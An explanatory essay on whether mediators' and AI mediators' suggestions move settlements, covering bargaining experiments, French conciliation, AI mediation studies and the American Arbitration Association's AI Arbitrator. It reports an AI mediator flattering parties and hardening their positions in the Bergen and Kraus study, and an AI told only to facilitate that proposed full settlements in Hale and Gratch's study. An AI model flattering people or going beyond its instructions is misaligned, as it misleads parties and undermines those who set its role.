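Acceptance rates are the easiest figures to collect, but they measure influence poorly. If a mediator listens until both sides are close to $14,000 and then proposes $14,000, nearly everyone will accept, but almost all of them would have settled there anyway. People also accept a well-judged proposal on its merits, just as a fully informed homeowner would approve 70% of the surveyor's recommendations.

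Pass-through is the share of a change in the suggested settlement that carries over to the final settlement. If raising the suggestion by $2,000 raises the settlement by $1,000, the pass-through is 0.5. To measure it, an experimenter has to vary the suggestion for reasons unrelated to the dispute, ideally at random. Pass-through could be high even if the parties often reject the mediator's figures, as long as they settle closer to those figures than they otherwise would have.

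A high pass-through doesn't prove that people deferred either, in the sense of accepting a proposal because of who or what made it. If an arbitrator gives the recommendation 80% of the weight, a self-interested homeowner would produce a pass-through of about 0.8 without deferring to anyone. To detect deference, an experimenter would have to keep the figure, the reasons and the fallback the same and change only the supposed author.

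The average settlement also depends on which disputes are counted. If a suggestion of $16,000 drives away the homeowners who would have fought hardest over the price, those who remain were willing to pay more from the start, so the average rises even if the suggestion changed nobody's mind.

### A suggestion halfway through the bargaining

In Dickinson and Hunnicutt's 2005 experiment, 104 students bargained in 52 anonymous pairs. Each pair played 20 three-minute rounds, and the analysis covers 1,038 of the 1,040 rounds. In each round, a buyer and a seller divided $2 by agreeing on a number. The buyer wanted a low number and the seller a high one, with each point worth half a cent. At 500 each would get $1, but neither knew the other's payoffs, and they could exchange only numerical offers.

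In some rounds, a pair that failed to agree got nothing. In others, a computer arbitrator picked the result for them at random from a bell curve centred on 500, with a standard deviation of 60 points, or 30 cents. In the remaining rounds, a computer also interrupted the bargaining halfway through to suggest a number drawn from the same curve. The players knew in advance whether the suggestion would count for 20% or 80% of any later award.

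| | Suggestion has 20% weight | Suggestion has 80% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 258 | 260 |
| Agreed before the suggestion | 106 | 115 |
| Agreed after the suggestion | 77 | 59 |
| Did not agree | 75 (29%) | 86 (33%) |
| Later agreements within 60 points of the suggestion | 53 of 77 (69%) | 38 of 59 (64%) |
| The same, after extreme suggestions only | 9 of 24 (38%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |

Disputes were most common when there was an arbitrator but no suggestion, about 27 percentage points more likely than when failure left both players with nothing. Adding a suggestion made this increase smaller, so Dickinson and Hunnicutt conclude that its benefit as a focal point outweighed the harm from reducing uncertainty. Disputes were slightly more common with the heavier weight, as the theory about uncertainty predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

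The suggested number can't explain the whole improvement, because most agreements came before the players had seen it. The interruption created an extra deadline, and many pairs settled just before it. Of the pairs that received a suggestion, 51% then agreed when it had little weight and 41% when it had a lot.

The figures of 69% and 64% are not strong evidence that settlements followed the suggestions, because the suggestions were usually close to 500, where many pairs would have settled anyway. Of the 77 later agreements in the low-weight rounds, 24 came after an extreme suggestion (at least 60 points from 500) and 53 came after one closer to the middle. If every pair had ignored the suggestion and settled at exactly 500, 53 of the 77 agreements would still have been within 60 points of it, the same number the experiment found. The same calculation for the high-weight rounds gives 38 of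 59, which also matches.

The extreme suggestions are a better test, because a pair that settled at exactly 500 would not count as close to one. Even so, if agreements had scattered around 500 with a standard deviation of 40 points, regardless of what the computer suggested, about a quarter would have landed near an extreme suggestion by chance. The observed shares of 38% and 52% are higher, which suggests that the computer had some influence on the settlements.

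The sample is too small to show whether extra weight made the suggestion more influential. With 24 agreements at low weight, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 57%; with 21 at high weight, it could be anywhere from 32% to 72%. These ranges probably understate the uncertainty because they treat each agreement as independent, although the same pairs played repeatedly.

With the high weight, it is also surprising that more agreements weren't close to the suggestion. After a suggestion of 600, the expected award was 580, so a seller had little reason to accept much less. For any extreme suggestion the experiment was likely to produce, the expected award was well within 60 points of the suggestion. Yet 10 of the 21 agreements were more than 60 points from the suggestion. In these pairs, one player settled for noticeably less than the arbitrator would probably have awarded,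 which seems to reflect attachment to the middle more than deference to the computer.

Dickinson and Hunnicutt also found that women responded differently. With a heavily weighted suggestion, disputes were 14 percentage points less likely in pairs with one woman than in all-male pairs, and 24 points less likely in all-female pairs. In all-male pairs, such a suggestion made little difference compared with no suggestion. The researchers had not predicted this gender difference, and dividing 52 pairs into three groups leaves few in each, so the result needs to be replicated.

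### A suggestion that the arbitrator ignores

*Nonbinding Recommendations* (Dickinson and Hunnicutt, 2010) reports a follow-up with 77 pairs that separates the two effects more cleanly. In some rounds, the players received a suggestion that they knew the arbitrator would ignore. This suggestion could not make the award more predictable, so any effect had to come from something else.

Most of the arbitrators in this experiment also considered the players' final offers, and gave more weight to the midpoint between those offers the closer together the offers were. The table shows how often bargaining ended in a dispute.

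| If the players fail to agree | Without a suggestion | With a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 11% | 11% |
| Arbitrator ignores their final offers | 40% | Not tested |
| Arbitrator considers their final offers | 50% | 36% if the suggestion has no weight, 42% at 20%, 43% at 50%, 37% at 80% |

The 50% and 36% are worth comparing because the arbitrator's rule was the same in both cases, and the only difference was a number with no official standing. Adjusting for experience and past disputes shrinks the gap to about 9 percentage points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. The 50% also comes from only 100 rounds, or about 20 pairs playing five rounds each.

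The other figures don't fit the theory about uncertainty very well. Disputes were most common when the suggestion had 50% of the weight, but if a more predictable award discouraged settlement, they should have peaked at 80%. Dickinson and Hunnicutt say their model can't explain the peak at 50%.

The researchers think the suggestion works by correcting optimism. In a related experiment, buyers expected the arbitrator to choose 484 on average and sellers expected 516, although both had been told that the average was 500. A suggestion near 500 could make each side more realistic. This explanation is plausible, but the players had already seen a list of 100 numbers from the same curve, so one more number should hardly have changed a careful player's mind.

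Their evidence against anchoring is that when there was no arbitrator to have beliefs about, a suggestion left the dispute rate unchanged at 11%. But a rate that low left little room for improvement, and anchoring could change the price without changing how often people settle. Buyers' final positions followed the suggestion about as closely without an arbitrator as with one, which Dickinson and Hunnicutt accept is consistent with anchoring.

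The same data give a rough estimate of pass-through, the amount the settlement rises for each extra point suggested. In the equation for agreed settlements, a suggestion of R points contributes −0.20R + 0.00047R², so an extra point adds −0.20 + 0.00094R, or about 0.27 when R is 500. At that rate, raising the suggestion by $2,000 in the kitchen dispute would raise the settlement by about $540. When there was no arbitrator, the estimate falls to about 0.09. Both estimates are imprecise because the equation explains only 5% of the variation in settlements.

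Across the rounds with both an arbitrator and a suggestion, the suggestion's average weight in the award was about 0.29. If players had bargained only with the likely award in mind, the pass-through would therefore have been about 0.29, almost the same as the estimate. This supports the claim that people stay in control when proposals don't bind them. The suggestion made settlement more likely, but players followed it on price only about as far as its effect on the award gave them reason to, and hardly at all when it couldn't affect an award.

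### A conciliator who changed little

A more recent experiment also casts doubt on the improvement in settlement rates. Belarouci, Lenglin and Suchon (2025), in *Conciliation, Social Preferences, and Pre-Trial Settlement*, had pairs of participants, mostly students, bargain for 60 seconds over how to divide a loss of €10. If they failed to agree, a computer imposed a split it had already picked at random, representing a court judgment, and each lost another €1. Each participant had a 50% chance of learning this judgment in advance.

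In half of the experimental conditions, a third participant acted as conciliator. The conciliator always knew the judgment, had no money at stake and could suggest any number of splits. A suggestion took effect only if one litigant proposed it to the other and the other agreed.

Across 1,670 negotiations, 29% failed, and having a conciliator made no significant difference. It raised the failure rate by an estimated 0.2 percentage points when every split was equally likely and 2 points when the judgment was always extreme. The estimates rule out a fall of more than about 7 points in either case, so there was no improvement as large as the one in Dickinson and Hunnicutt's follow-up.

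The conciliator also had no average effect on the agreed splits, which were no closer to equality or to the judgment. But pairs with a conciliator agreed sooner and after fewer offers. The conciliator also led to more equal agreements when both litigants had shared money selfishly in an earlier test.

The conciliator could have influenced many settlements without changing the average split, by pulling some pairs towards equality and others away from it, so an average effect of zero does not mean that the pass-through was zero. The experiment compared bargaining with and without a conciliator but did not randomly vary what the conciliator suggested. It therefore shows that a conciliator may not improve bargaining overall, but provides much less evidence about whether a particular suggestion moves a particular pair.

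### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the litigants already had a focal point. They could see that half of the €10 loss was €5, and equal splits were most common when neither knew the judgment. A conciliator's suggestion had to compete with that equal split, and often with the conciliator's own earlier suggestions. Dickinson and Hunnicutt, by contrast, had deliberately hidden the midpoint by keeping each player's payoffs secret and telling buyers and sellers to bargain within different ranges, so the computer's number gave their players something to agree on.

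Many of the conciliators' suggestions were also unattractive to the stronger side. Suppose the judgment would split a loss €9 to €1. The conciliators' first suggestions typically moved a little under half of the way from an equal split to the judgment, here to about €6.90 and €3.10. If the favoured litigant knows the judgment, she can refuse, pay the €1 penalty and lose €2 in total instead of €3.10, so she has no reason to accept the suggestion, though it may be fairer. By contrast, Dickinson and Hunnicutt's awards clustered around the middle, so most of their suggestions were close to what both players could expect anyway.

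Trust in the mediator may matter too. Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, in *When Does Mediation Work?*, gave pairs a task in which nobody could be sure whether a better score came from effort or luck, and then had them bargain. A mediator's recommendation did not consistently make agreements more frequent, faster or fairer. In preliminary results, participants who trusted the mediator did better on all three, especially when the recommendation combined the views of several mediators. But people who trust a mediator may also be easier to bargain with, so making a mediator more trustworthy might not produce the same gains.

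Dickinson and Hunnicutt's computer had no motives for the players to suspect. It used a rule they had read about, and the number it suggested came from the same source as the award. However, a rule and a neutral computer are not always enough to get a proposal accepted. In the experiment by Casella and colleagues, participants also rejected many of the computer mediator's proposals.

The cost of disagreement probably doesn't explain the difference. Arbitration was free in Dickinson and Hunnicutt's experiments, while failing to agree cost the French litigants €2 between them, a fifth of the amount in dispute. If anything, that cost should have made the French litigants more willing to accept a suggestion.

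### Acceptance rates in real disputes

Resolution rates from real disputes look encouraging but are hard to interpret. In France, volunteer conciliators handle disputes between neighbours, between tenants and landlords, and between consumers and businesses. The French law and justice research institute IERDJ (2024) reports that between 2003 and 2019 they resolved 58% of the cases people brought to them directly and 61% of those judges referred. In Italy, the comparable rate was 42% in 2017.

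These rates count all settlements, whether or not the conciliator proposed the terms. Much of a conciliator's work is letting people speak and rephrasing what they say. The rates also don't show how many disputes would have settled without help. In Belarouci and colleagues' experiment, around 70% of the pairs reached agreement whether or not they had a conciliator, so a 60% success rate in real cases is compatible with conciliators making a big difference or almost none.

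Results also depend on who takes part. About 30% of commercial cases in France ended with a formal record that one side had not taken part, which IERDJ attributes to unwilling businesses. Ministère de la Justice (2025) reports that resolution rates have been falling. A 2016 law made an attempt at conciliation compulsory before some lawsuits, which may have brought in more people who did not want to settle, though the fall could have other causes.

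The same difficulty affects acceptance rates for construction dispute boards' recommendations, court-run non-binding arbitration and mediators' proposals. The most serious disputes tend to go to binding procedures, as Dickinson and Hunnicutt note, so a non-binding procedure can have a high success rate because it handles easier cases. Parties may also leave an award unchallenged more because a trial is expensive than because the award is good.

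French courts provide some evidence on that last point. Conciliators settled more cases for the time and resources they used in districts where lawsuits took longer. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if people accept settlements partly to avoid the wait. A homeowner can refuse $14,000 whether she would wait six months or two years for a judge, but the longer wait gives her more reason to accept.

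## Do people defer to AI mediators?

In those experiments, the suggestions came from a random draw, a fixed rule or another participant. A language model can read the whole case file, question each side in private and write a detailed proposal in seconds, so people may respond differently to its suggestions.

Experiments since 2024 have found that people often rate an AI mediator's work above a human's, but also override a lot of AI advice. None of these experiments randomly varied the settlement an AI mediator suggested and measured how far the final settlement moved with it. The evidence on deference is therefore indirect, and it is still unknown how much an AI mediator's suggestions move final settlements.

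### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It takes a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and writes a statement that a small group with opposing views can endorse.

Each member of the group first writes a short opinion with reasons. One language model drafts candidate statements from these opinions, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system runs a simulated election using the predicted rankings as ballots.

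The members then rank the leading statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system drafts revised statements from these critiques, runs the election again and asks for another ranking. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to one another.

The way the system counts votes has a large effect on what it writes. Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing their street to cars, and the second model predicts these rankings:

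| Neighbours | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Close it | Close it at weekends | Keep it open |
| 2 | Keep it open | Close it at weekends | Close it |
| 1 | Close it at weekends | Close it | Keep it open |

Weekend closure beats each alternative by three votes to two. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine can use, would choose weekend closure because it always picks an option that beats every other one head to head. If only first choices counted, weekend closure would come last with one vote.

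Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, with just over 56% favouring the AI's statements (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). Groups were also less divided after the process than before it, and a representative British sample gave similar results.

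When an AI mediator's statement sums up other people's reasons, readers may change their opinions because it contains a good argument, not because they defer to the mediator. Tessler and colleagues found no statistical relationship between biases in the statements and how opinions moved. This is some evidence that the machine was not steering people, but the researchers did not test this by slanting the statements at random.

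The preference for the AI's statements does not show that people deferred to an AI, because the AI and the human mediators wrote different things. The participants also gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. A homeowner could endorse "some of the tiling is good and some is poor" and still refuse to pay more than $12,000.

### Is agreement the right target?

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, objects in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the system optimises for agreement and risks becoming a "consensus machine". He argues that people learn what others value partly through friction and emotion, which the system removes. He also points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another.

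Sætra also worries that people may examine an AI's statements less critically if they believe it is neutral. But he suggests that perceived neutrality could make people less likely to endorse an offer from a machine than one from a person, because they see the machine as having no emotions or strategic motives.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes two related criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing the training data, target and counting method builds in a view of what discussion is for. On the neighbours' street, whoever chooses the counting method may also be choosing whether the neighbours get weekend closure or something else.

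*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler et al., 2026) says that common ground can include a clear account of what a group still disagrees about, and that the AI's statements are proposals that people can criticise or reject. Private participation also spares people the pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

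The essay concedes that this format does little to build trust or empathy, and that optimising for endorsement in very large groups could produce bland statements. It also reports that the machine gave minority views more than proportional weight after the critique round, so the search for agreement did not simply favour the majority.

This reply relies on people being able to reject a statement that misrepresents them. To do that, they need to notice the misrepresentation, which is easy with five opinions and very hard with a thousand. The essay suggests showing people the rankings the system has predicted for them so that they can correct mistakes.

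*Habermolt* (2026) moves further from direct participation. It gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them, so that they do not have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. This saves time, but the person sees less of the discussion and so might miss a mistake.

### An AI mediator in an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a mediator in a dispute closer to the one about the kitchen. In this September 2026 experiment, 164 people each played an online seller whose customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew. The customer said it was the wrong jersey and wanted a refund. The seller said the customer had misread the listing. Each had also posted a bad review of the other.

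OpenAI's GPT-4o played every buyer, because many human buyers in this scenario don't get angry and the researchers wanted disputes that needed a mediator. The two sides had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator and some had none. In the AI version, a small GPT-5 model read each message and scored the need to intervene from one to ten. If the score was above seven, the full GPT-5 model wrote to both sides. The human mediators were 50 online workers, not trained professionals. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

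| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | None |

The differences in impasse rates were not statistically significant. With so few disputes, the results are compatible with the AI lowering the impasse rate by about 25 percentage points compared with no mediator, or raising it by about 11. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI helped people settle.

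It did find that sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI's messages, with the average falling from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators made no significant difference. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with human ratings for anger and compassion, but poorly or not at all for fear and sadness.

The AI may also have helped the two sides find better deals. Each side divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered. The buyer always gave 57 points to a refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. Suppose a seller gave 60 points to getting that review removed and 20 to avoiding a refund. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, the buyer scores 14 on these two issues and the seller 20. If they trade a full refund for removal of the review, the buyer scores 57 and the seller 60.

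Hale and Gratch found that the AI did better than the human mediators when the two sides' priorities differed more. The result was significant for the sellers' scores and just short of it for the combined scores. Disputes that ended in a walkout scored zero, so part of this advantage could come from the AI group having fewer impasses, and that difference may itself be due to chance.

### When a facilitator starts proposing terms

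The AI and human mediators received the same basic instructions, which were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible and to step in only if necessary. The AI was also prompted to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. These instructions sound like facilitative mediation.

The AI often proposed terms. In one message, it asked whether the parties would consider either of two packages. The buyer could return the jersey for a full refund and pay for shipping, or keep it and take a partial refund. Either way, both sides would update their reviews. A typical suggestion from a human mediator was that everybody would have to compromise.

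The AI proposed complete settlements, although it phrased them as questions and both sides could ignore it. Hale and Gratch therefore suggest that language models may naturally tend towards evaluative mediation.

The researchers had also asked the mediators to look for agreements that would benefit both sides, which may have encouraged proposals. But the human mediators had the same goal, with a bonus for achieving it, and suggested far fewer trade-offs. A promise that an AI will only facilitate is therefore weak evidence of what it will do, and anyone relying on it would need to check the transcripts.

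The difference matters because only the AI could see both sides' priorities. The seller could choose between the two packages or refuse both, but he couldn't know which others the AI had left out, or whether one of them would have suited him better.

Some commercial services don't try to avoid this. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes an AI mediator called Adri that privately asks each side what happened and what a solution might look like, then moves straight to a mediator's proposal. Adri doesn't estimate how a court would rule, so its proposals reflect the overlap between what the parties want more than the strength of their legal cases.

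How often an AI makes suggestions is also a poor guide to how often people follow them. Hale and Gratch did not vary the packages at random or report how many final deals matched one. The sellers also appear to have learned only afterwards that the mediator was an AI, so the experiment tested the AI's messages, not people's trust in machines.

### Judging a plan fair and accepting it

Many people are wary at first when they know that AI is involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 German participants were less willing to join a political discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study didn't show them anything an AI had produced for a discussion, so they were reacting to the idea of AI facilitation.

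In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, Park (2025) found that such scepticism can fade. In an online experiment, 1,000 people in South Korea took part in a simulated court-annexed mediation, a court-connected procedure in which the parties keep the right to refuse. The experiment compared a chatbot mediator with a human one, and AI-written settlement plans with human-written ones.

Participants became much less sceptical after going through the process and reading the plan. They often judged the AI's plans to be fairer and more accurate than the human ones. But neither the chatbot nor the AI's plans significantly changed how willing people were to accept a plan.

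This counts against both strong deference to AI and strong aversion to it, since deference should have raised acceptance of AI-written proposals and aversion should have lowered it.

In a later summary, Park (2026) reports that perceptions of fairness and accuracy "fully mediated" acceptance. In statistics, this means that the AI's authorship affected acceptance only by changing how fair and accurate the plan seemed. The two findings are compatible if the effect was small. Suppose AI authorship raised fairness ratings by 0.3 points, and each extra point raised acceptance by 10 percentage points. Acceptance would then rise by 3 percentage points, which an experiment with 1,000 people could easily miss.

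Accepting a plan because it seems fair is sensible only if plans that seem fair usually are. But language models write well, and a homeowner who knows nothing about floors may be judging mainly the quality of the writing.

The type of explanation also affected acceptance. A general explanation of the rules increased it when the mediator was a chatbot, but an explanation specific to the case reduced it when a human had written the plan. A mediator may therefore be able to change how many people accept a plan without changing its terms, and an experiment on pass-through alone would not detect this.

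### How often people override AI advice

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that help one player in a negotiation. Unlike a neutral mediator, such an agent is on the player's side, so the player has no reason to suspect it of favouring the other side. We might therefore expect people to follow it more readily than they would a mediator.

In the experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games, with a different form of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change or reject. A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could also act without help on any turn.

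| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers made with AI help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| What players did with the help | 71% sent the AI's offer unchanged | 31% changed their own offer | They had no chance to change anything |
| Group's gain, as a share of the maximum, compared with no AI | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

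Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their offers and left 71% of its suggestions unchanged, so only about 39% of all offers in the adviser games exactly matched the AI's recommendation. When players changed a suggestion, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. When players with a coach responded to someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time, even if the AI recommended the opposite.

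These overrides may have reduced players' gains. In the adviser games, accepted offers made with AI help created about 20% more value for the two traders than those players made alone. Groups gained most when they had access to the delegate, which players couldn't correct, but that gain was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues adjusted for multiple comparisons.

Frequent overrides support the claim that people stay in control when proposals aren't binding. But the 71% acceptance rate among people who had asked for advice is also high. Some of them may have deferred to the adviser, while others may have agreed with its advice.

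Aghion and Tirole's model implies that urgency makes people rely more on whoever proposes, but time pressure seems to have had the opposite effect in the chip game. Players had 60 seconds for each turn and the AI took more than 10 of them to respond, so people in a hurry had a reason to act alone. Zhu and colleagues think this delay reduced the use of the adviser and the coach. A faster model might meet less resistance.

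### Influence before the bargaining starts

A mediator can also affect a settlement by changing what people want before they meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied the private conversations that some mediators hold to prepare each side. They asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked for 8 to 10 minutes to an AI system built on GPT-4o, and 18 talked to a professional mediator.

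Trust in the mediator rose by about 0.65 points on a five-point scale in both groups. The AI system also estimated the students' preferences with 36% less error than the professionals did.

However, 37% of the AI's messages contained praise or agreement, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. On average, students rated the disputed issues as 0.20 points more important after talking to the AI and 0.36 points less important after talking to a human. The AI seems to have made students more attached to their positions, while the human mediators seem to have made them more flexible.

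The AI was instructed not to suggest outcomes, so it had this effect without proposing anything. If a private chat convinces the homeowner that the uneven floor is serious, she may refuse $14,000 that she would have accepted an hour earlier. Her refusal would look independent of the mediator, although the mediator had helped cause it.

Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the prompts so that the AI would challenge people more, and tested this version on 22 other students. The share of affirming messages fell to 17%. Trust still rose, but no longer by a statistically significant amount. So people may trust an AI mediator more when it flatters them, though the samples are small and the researchers did not compare the two versions directly. They also did not follow the students into an actual negotiation, so nobody knows whether the effects would last long enough to change a settlement.

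### Predicting a settlement without influencing it

To suggest a good figure, a mediator has to estimate where the parties could settle. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* (2025) describes how one practitioner tested a language model on this task, giving it the papers from twelve anonymised disputes but not their outcomes. In every case, the model's estimate was within 10% of the actual settlement.

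Following the prompts, the model summarised the dispute, listed the possible results of a trial, estimated how likely each one was and then calculated the weighted average. In the kitchen dispute, it might give the builder a 50% chance of winning $14,000, a 30% chance of $11,000 and a 20% chance of $18,000. The weighted average is $13,900, which the model could suggest to both sides.

Twelve out of twelve is impressive, but the practitioner refined the prompts carefully to achieve this. If some of that refinement used the same twelve disputes, the model might do worse on new ones.

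The test also provides no evidence of deference, because the parties had settled before the model produced its figures. If the model had suggested those figures during the mediations, many parties might have accepted them, but most of the settlements would have been about the same without it.

An experimenter would have to vary the model's figure at random to separate prediction from influence. If the average settlement did not change with the figure, the model would be predicting settlements well but not influencing them.

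Even an accurate model could influence the result. In the kitchen dispute, a figure within 10% of a $14,000 settlement could be anywhere from $12,600 to $15,400. That covers 70% of the $4,000 range between the least the builder would take and the most the homeowner would pay. A small bias towards builders could therefore shift a large part of that $4,000, and the model would still pass the practitioner's test.

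The practitioner expected most people to distrust a number with no apparent basis. The proposal was to build their confidence in the AI by showing them a short report, then a more detailed analysis, and then the figure. This may help people recognise a good suggestion, but could also make them less likely to question a bad one.

### What an experiment on pass-through would need

The studies fall short of measuring pass-through for different reasons.

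| Study | What it compared | What a measure of pass-through would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Statements by an AI and by humans | Something to divide, and randomly slanted statements |
| Hale and Gratch | An AI mediator, a human mediator and none | Randomly varied packages |
| Park | AI and human mediators and plans | Plans with randomly varied terms |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three kinds of help for one player | A neutral AI and randomly varied proposals |
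| Bergen and Kraus | Preparation by an AI and by humans | A proposal and an actual negotiation |
| Kluwer Mediation Blog | A model's figures and past settlements | Parties who see the figure before they settle |

A large registered trial comes closer to testing whether people defer to AI mediators. Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, describes an experiment in which pairs of people divide 100 points. Each player has a private fallback of between 0 and 100 points and asks for a number of points. If the two requests total 100 or less, the platform proposes to give both players what they asked for and split the remainder equally.

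If the requests add up to more than 100, one version of the platform predicts each player's fallback from their request and proposes a compromise based on the predictions. If the players ask for 62 and 42, for example, it might propose 60.5 and 39.5. Both players then accept or reject the proposal, and a rejection leaves each with their fallback.

Players can't bargain after the platform makes a proposal, so any settlement they then reach is exactly what it proposed. Pass-through among those settlements is therefore 1 by design, and the informative result will be how often people accept. Someone with a fallback of 30 who accepts 39.5 is taking the better deal, but someone with a fallback of 45 who accepts it has either made a mistake or deferred to the algorithm.

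As of the trial's July 2026 update, the researchers had not posted acceptance rates or settlements. They did report an early finding that players asked for about the same amounts whether or not the algorithm could step in after an impasse.

The researchers then added a version that reduces the players' requests by 50% more than the standard algorithm does, with identical instructions. If the standard version treats a request for 62 as a sign that the player's fallback is 50, the new version would use 44. Because it usually lowers both sides' figures, it will propose a compromise in more disputes, but the split it proposes may change very little. It is therefore less useful for testing whether people will follow an algorithm to a different split than for testing whether an algorithm should step in more often.

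Two other registered experiments had no posted results when their researchers last updated the registrations. In *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt (2026) plan to compare a rule-based mediator with free bargaining among 480 people and record which proposals they accept. They will also test whether seeing the other side's gender changes the results. The study is due to run until March 2027.

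*Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* (Huang, Liu and Tang, 2024) describes a planned field experiment with a mediation centre in China. In half of 5,000 loan disputes, the human mediator would see an AI's estimate of how likely the case was to settle. Any influence the AI had would come through the mediator. A mediator who saw a 20% estimate might give up on the case sooner, and the borrower might never learn that an AI had been involved.

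## What happens when a ruling drafted by an AI binds the parties?

People in those experiments could nearly always reject the AI's proposal, but a homeowner who has agreed to binding arbitration can't reject the award. The American Arbitration Association now runs a service in which an AI writes the first draft of such awards.

### What makes an award bind

The homeowner is bound because she agreed to the procedure in advance, whether in the building contract or after the tiles came loose.

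Courts mostly refuse to review whether a binding arbitration ruling was right. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court listed the only grounds on which Quebec law lets a court annul an award, including an invalid arbitration agreement, a departure from the agreed procedure and a result contrary to public policy. A court can't annul an award just because it is surprising or legally weak. American law is about as strict. Law professor David Horton explained in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that US courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

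Courts in most countries also recognise foreign awards and help to collect the money, under a 1958 treaty called the New York Convention.

These rules make it more important to check an AI's draft carefully. If the AI misjudges a photograph of the floor and adds $3,000 to what the homeowner owes, a court will probably enforce the ruling unless the human arbitrator catches the mistake first.

### How the AI Arbitrator works

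The association opened its AI Arbitrator to cases in November 2025. According to the launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it took only two-party construction disputes in which both parties had opted in and an arbitrator could decide the case from documents, without witnesses.

The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Law360 (2025) reports a training set of about 1,400 cases, while Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports over 1,500 awards. The system is therefore likely to rule much as the association's arbitrators have, including any habits they share that a homeowner might think unfair.

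If the builder and the homeowner both choose arbitration under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), they agree to let an AI make "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. The builder pays $2,500 for the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. That is more than a third of the $7,000 difference between the two sides' repair estimates.

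He files his evidence and arguments, she answers, and he replies. Neither the AI nor the human may consider anything outside these submissions. The AI summarises each side's filings, and both sides can comment on the summaries. If the AI has overlooked the loose tiles by the door, the homeowner can point this out. This is her last chance to correct the system, because the parties never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* product page.

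| Stage | What the AI does | What the parties can do | What the human arbitrator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Writes them | Correct them and comment | Reads the comments |
| Appointment | Picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster | Object, for example because of bias | Discloses any conflict of interest |
| Key issues | Lists and analyses them | Nothing | Edits them and gives feedback |
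| Award | Drafts the reasons and the amounts | Read the signed version | Approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs |

The award comes within five business days of the deadline for comments on the summaries, barring exceptional circumstances. After that, the arbitrator can fix a typing or calculation error but can't reconsider who should have won.

The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory. They then promise not to cite it in any later arbitration or lawsuit, so it doesn't influence later rulings as a fact-finder's report can. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 record the correction of a software fault that had made new cases binding by default. People who file a case now have to choose between binding and advisory. The same update fixed a fault that had let arbitrators move on to the amounts before giving their required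 feedback on the key issues.

### Savings and take-up

The American Arbitration Association says that the system saves 20–25% of the time and 35–45% of the cost of an ordinary case decided on documents. These are its own figures and predate the first award. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost to early testing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not issued an award by March 2026. The product page now lists similar numbers as "early results", without a count of completed cases.

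The association also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a saving of 40–50%, or about twice the other claim. The rules allow up to 40 business days for the written stages when there is no counterclaim, and five more for the award. That is nine weeks, not counting time for the parties to comment on the summaries, so a case can finish in 45 days only if the parties file early.

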